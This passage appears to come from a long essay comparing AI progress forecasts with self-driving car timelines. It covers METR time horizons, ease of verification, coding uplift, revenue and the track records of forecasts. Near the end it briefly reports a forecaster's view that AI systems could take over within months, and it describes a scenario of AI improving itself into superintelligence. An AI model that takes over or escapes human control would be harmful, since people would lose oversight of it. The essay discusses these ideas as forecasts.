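Events in 2026 support the critics on AI work that a person reviews. Customers pay for AI agents that often fail, because most failures only waste time, so AI companies can earn money with one nine of reliability (90%) and improve the product while people use it. A robotaxi company can't remove the driver until it has most of the nines it needs. Karpathy's warning applies more strongly to agents that run important systems with nobody checking, because they are more like a driverless car.

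METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has measured how reliability falls as tasks get longer. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then records which tasks an AI model completes. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds 50% of the time. Its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Both rows below use METR's original set of tasks.

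| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About 1 hour | About 15 minutes | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 10.7 |

In nine months the first horizon grew nearly fivefold and the second not quite twofold. That looks like Karpathy's gap between what a model can sometimes do and what it does dependably. To find the horizons, METR fits a curve to each model's results:

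odds of success = (50% horizon ÷ task length)^β

A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so β is 1 for the older model and about 0.58 for the newer one. Extending the curves to 99%, or odds of 99 to 1, shrinks the horizons to about 36 seconds for the older model and 7 seconds for the newer one. The newer model is unlikely to have been less reliable on very short tasks, so the curve is probably a poor guide that far from the data. Even the 50% horizon for Opus 4.5 was uncertain, with a 95% range from under two hours to over twenty.

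The gap does suggest how long a user has to wait for better reliability. If both horizons grow at the same rate,

wait = doubling time × log₂(50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon)

METR's 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, and about every four months towards the end of that period. At these rates, and with the newer model's ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons, AI would go from completing a task half the time to completing it four times in five in 14 to 24 months. That is a real delay, but much shorter than the self-driving industry's. However, 80% reliability is still less than one nine (90%), and METR's data don't show how long the later nines will take.

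METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, doesn't show whether repeated attempts would help. If the model's failures are random, three attempts at such a task will include at least one success 87.5% of the time, and seven attempts will include one 99.2% of the time. But more attempts won't help if the model always completes the same half of the tasks and always fails the rest. The horizon also doesn't measure how dangerous the failures are, because METR counts both an unfinished program and a deleted database as failures.

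### Whether anyone can check the work

More attempts help only if there is a way to identify a successful one. A programmer can test seven versions of a program and keep one that passes, but a self-driving car gets only one attempt at each left turn.

There is strong evidence that ease of checking matters. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the 50% horizon on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check is around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. The writer had expected a factor of about 4. On randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies, the horizon is a half to a third as long as on METR's tasks. The same systems can therefore handle tasks 40 to 60 times as long when checking is easy as they can in an AI company's ordinary work.

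Mathematics is the extreme case, because a computer can check a formal proof line by line. In November 2026 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The first version ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, which is too long for anyone to read carefully. Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, but the statement is much shorter than the proof.

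Christiano's distinction between jobs that people can check and jobs they can't has therefore held up well. It supports drawing a weak lesson from self-driving cars for coding and mathematics, and a stronger one for work whose results take months to judge, such as running a department or deciding which research to fund. By most definitions, a general AI has to do both kinds of work.

### Computers on board, and software that writes software

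Kokotajlo points out that a car can carry only limited computing power. He estimated that a network ten times as large would add tens of thousands of dollars to the price of a Tesla and cut its range by 6%, and that one a hundred times as large would not be feasible for at least a decade. A company that trains a chatbot can buy more chips. The computation used to train leading models has grown about 3.6-fold a year, and no car's battery could support that growth for long.

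This difference is real, but it explains less of the delay than Kokotajlo thought. Waymo, Zoox and Baidu all run taxis on computers that fit in a car, and Waymo was already doing so in 2020. Bigger computers might have helped them do this sooner, though nobody can say by how much.

Patel suggested that general AI also has the advantage of starting later. Self-driving engineers spent years getting cars to recognise objects and to guess what a waving pedestrian wants. Today's large models already have much of that general understanding, so moving AI into a new occupation may be more like taking a working robotaxi to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy wasn't sure, because he thought the models still made too many mistakes for anyone to say how much they provide without further engineering.

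The last premise is feedback. Unlike robotaxis, which don't design their successors, AI that writes code can speed up the people building the next AI. Forecasters measure this as coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. Estimates for 2026 vary widely. METR's study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because programmers who valued AI were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff gave answers averaging 4 when asked in April. Kokotajlo settled on 2, according to an August report by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group he works with.

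Faster coding doesn't speed up research by the same amount. If coding takes up a share c of the work and AI makes it u times faster,

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − c) + c ÷ u)

Suppose coding takes up half the time spent on AI research. If AI doubles the speed of coding, research as a whole becomes 1.33 times as fast. Even a 20-fold increase in coding speed makes research only 1.9 times as fast, because researchers still have to choose experiments and wait for computers to run them. AI has started to speed up its own development, and no robotaxi company had anything like this feedback. But the feedback becomes powerful only if AI also takes over the other half of the work, which is harder to check.

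### The distance between ability and use

Waymo needed about six years to get from a perfect private ride to a public service, and another five or so to reach ten cities. AI companies have turned ability into sales much faster. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's went from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. Patel had given a reason to expect this, which Karpathy accepted: serving one more AI customer takes a little computing time, whereas adding one more robotaxi takes a whole car.

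AI revenue is weaker evidence about general AI than it looks, because most of it comes from tools that people supervise. The equivalent in driving is Level 2 driver assistance, which car makers sold to millions of people while robotaxis were still failing. Those sales didn't show that cars would soon be able to do without a driver.

Surveys of programmers have also been unreliable measures of how much the tools help. A randomized trial by METR found that experienced developers using early-2025 tools took longer on their tasks when allowed to use AI. Anthropic's April figure may similarly be too high, since people who like a tool tend to overrate it. If that bias stayed the same, though, the trend in such surveys would still be informative, and Anthropic's staff had put the figure at only 1.25 seven months earlier.

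Malcolm Murray, who worked on the *International AI Safety Report*, thought in January 2026 that people were starting to notice the enormous inertia of the real world. He said in HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which relays a Guardian article, that many people had moved their forecasts later over the previous year because AI was so good at some tasks and so poor at others. The revenue figures show that companies are buying AI despite this inertia, but they don't measure how quickly a company will let it work alone.

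### How AI forecasts have missed

Forecasts about AI have erred in both directions, whereas the self-driving forecasts that reached the newspapers mostly erred in one. At the end of 2024 and in early 2025, 421 people answered a survey about where AI would stand a year later. As a group they were optimistic about the speed of progress, and half expected that by 2030 machines could do every job better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI compared their median answers with the outcomes.

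| Measure | Level when asked | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing faults in real software | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
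| Americans who named computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | Under 0.5% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on most of the tests, and their largest errors were on questions about the world outside the laboratory. The revenue question gave them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that they would have forecast about $19 billion even with the correct one.

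They also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its ratings of its own models' danger, at 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 65% for acting without human control. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% each time.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on this survey as those who expected them later, so we can't tell from one year's results who is right about the next ten. Someone can predict test scores accurately and still be wrong about how much the scores matter.

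The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, has found larger errors where forecasters expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. In its 2022 tournament, the experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the strong forecasters gave it 2.3%. AI reached that standard in July 2025, giving the forecasts Brier scores of 0.84 and 0.95. In 2026 the institute concluded that its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress on such tests.

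Other forecasters expected too much. *2025 in AI predictions* rates Elon Musk's forecast that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" by 2025 mostly false. It also lists a forecast that gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's models would solve a million-dollar Millennium Prize problem during 2025. None did, but the Riemann Hypothesis is one of those problems, and if the proof stands, another company's AI helped solve it less than a year after the deadline.

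The most detailed test of optimism comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding early in 2027 and then rapidly improves itself into a superintelligence. In February 2026 they graded their own predictions in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that events had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The best model scored 74.5% on the software-repair test in mid-2025, compared with the 85% predicted. OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation four months later than predicted, but its revenue was slightly higher than predicted. METR's 80% horizon had grown at 1.04 times the predicted pace, or 0.66 times the pace shown in their original graph, which contained an error.

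A pace of 65% corresponds to a slip ratio of 0.35, because each year that passes brings the event only 0.65 years closer. The AI Futures Project got a higher pace, 75%, by averaging individual predictions instead of categories. By August, it put the pace at 70% to 90%, or a slip ratio of 0.1 to 0.3. Musk's ratio for full autonomy was 0.75, and the industry's in McKinsey's earlier surveys was between 1 and 1.5. So far, one of the boldest scenarios for AI has slipped much less than the standard promises about cars, although the people who wrote the scenario also graded it and chose which measures to include.

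These scores cover intermediate steps, and nobody can yet score a forecast of general AI itself. Karpathy's ride in a Waymo was also an intermediate step, and it came early.

### A forecast from biology

The best-known attempt to calculate from theory when general AI will arrive is the biological anchors report, which Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. She asked how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, and how soon companies could afford it. She estimated the amount of computation from several comparisons with living things, including the computation a human brain does and the total done by all animal brains over the course of evolution. She then took a weighted average of these estimates.

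In its simplest form, with steady growth, the calculation is

years to wait = log(computation needed ÷ computation used now) ÷ log(yearly growth)

GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. Suppose general AI needs a trillion times as much computation. If growth continued at the rate Cotra expected, about 3.6-fold a year, it would reach that level in 21.6 years, around 2041. That rate includes gains from better algorithms, which let the same chips achieve more. Cotra's own median forecast was in the 2050s, partly because she expected growth to slow.

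Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, objected that the whole method was unsound. He didn't trust the anchors, because a computer needn't work like a brain. Moravec had tried a similar comparison in 1988. Yudkowsky also expected someone to find a new approach that a steady trend in efficiency couldn't capture, as happened with aeroplanes, which nobody could build in 1900 but many people could in 1920. He thought that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first.

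Scott Alexander revisited the dispute in February 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. The effective computation behind leading models had grown 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. At the faster rate, the example above gives a wait of 11.7 years, until about 2031. Cotra had been nearly right about spending and the price of chips. Her big error was on algorithms, which she expected to make each unit of computation go 1.3 times as far every year, when the real figure was about 3.

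Cotra had relied mainly on one study of how much computing power researchers needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. The amount fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year, and she assumed slower progress for general AI because researchers can't aim at it directly. Later work showed that efficiency improves much faster on hard problems than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. In outside-view terms, she had picked the wrong reference class. She had warned readers that she spent less time estimating the rate of progress than on any other major part of the model.

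So the error Alexander found was in a measured trend, and the biological theory hasn't really been tested. The choice of anchor also matters more than he claims. He argues that the extremes cancel out, but training an AI on the scale of evolution would take about 10⁴⁵ operations, which moves the date from 2031 to 2041 even at the faster growth rate. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* makes the sharper criticism that the amount of computation needed was the hard part of the problem, and that Kokotajlo improved on the model by discarding the anchors and using his own estimate.

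Yudkowsky's record is also mixed, because his expectation of earlier dates looks better than his reason for it. In Alexander's view, no new approach has appeared that breaks the trends, though training models to spend longer on each problem did bend one of them in 2024. Yudkowsky's expectation can so far be checked only against later forecasts, because the 2050s are still a long way off. Cotra had moved her date to 2040 by 2022, and she came third out of 421 people in the survey for 2025.

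### Forecasts that extend a trend

Forecasters now rely more on trends in what AI can do, so they don't have to guess how much computation a mind requires. The AI Futures Project at first used METR's time horizons to predict when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The group now sees serious weaknesses in this method. Nobody knows what time horizon such a system would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree about how much the trend will accelerate.

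In August it added forecasts from revenue and from coding uplift. The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at a steady rate:

months to go = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 now and 20 for an automated coder, with a doubling every five months. These estimates put the automated coder 21 months away, in the spring of 2028. Replacing the 2 with the figure of 4 from Anthropic's staff moves the date to the autumn of 2027, and using 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a minimum, moves it to the spring of 2030. A large disagreement about current uplift thus changes the date by less than three years, whereas small changes to Perrone's inputs moved the robotaxi date by thousands of years. The date is stable because the method assumes the doubling will continue. If each doubling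 took ten months, the central date would also be 2030.

Self-driving cars also show the risk of extending a trend. In 2023 someone who replied to Kokotajlo's comparison projected the growth in Cruise's mileage and got a total of nearly a trillion miles by the end of 2027. Cruise no longer runs robotaxis, and Waymo, which took the lead, had driven about 0.03% of that distance by October 2026. Cruise's growth was real, but it came from a small fleet in its first years, and nobody could have predicted from the mileage that one accident would stop it.

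Forecasts from AI trends have also swung within a single year. In January 2026 the press reported that Kokotajlo's group had moved its forecast for autonomous coding to the early 2030s and for superintelligence to 2034. In February his own median for full automation of coding was 2029. On 10 November the AI Futures Project published an update titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. The forecast date had moved earlier as time passed, so the slip ratio was negative, unlike that of any robotaxi forecaster.

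The change followed a report by METR staff on the pace of work inside Anthropic. Around the same time, Christiano, who had given transformative AI a 30% chance by 2033, began predicting very rapid progress very soon. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz reports that Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants companies to pause. Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people are overreacting to one report, and he thinks much of its content should have changed their minds months earlier.

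All these dates depend on nobody choosing to slow development. The AI Futures Project now states that its forecasts are for development as fast as is technically feasible, and Mowshowitz expects later dates if companies or governments limit the pace. Robotaxi forecasters seldom stated this condition. It did not hold for Cruise in October 2023, when California took away the company's permits even though its cars could already drive.
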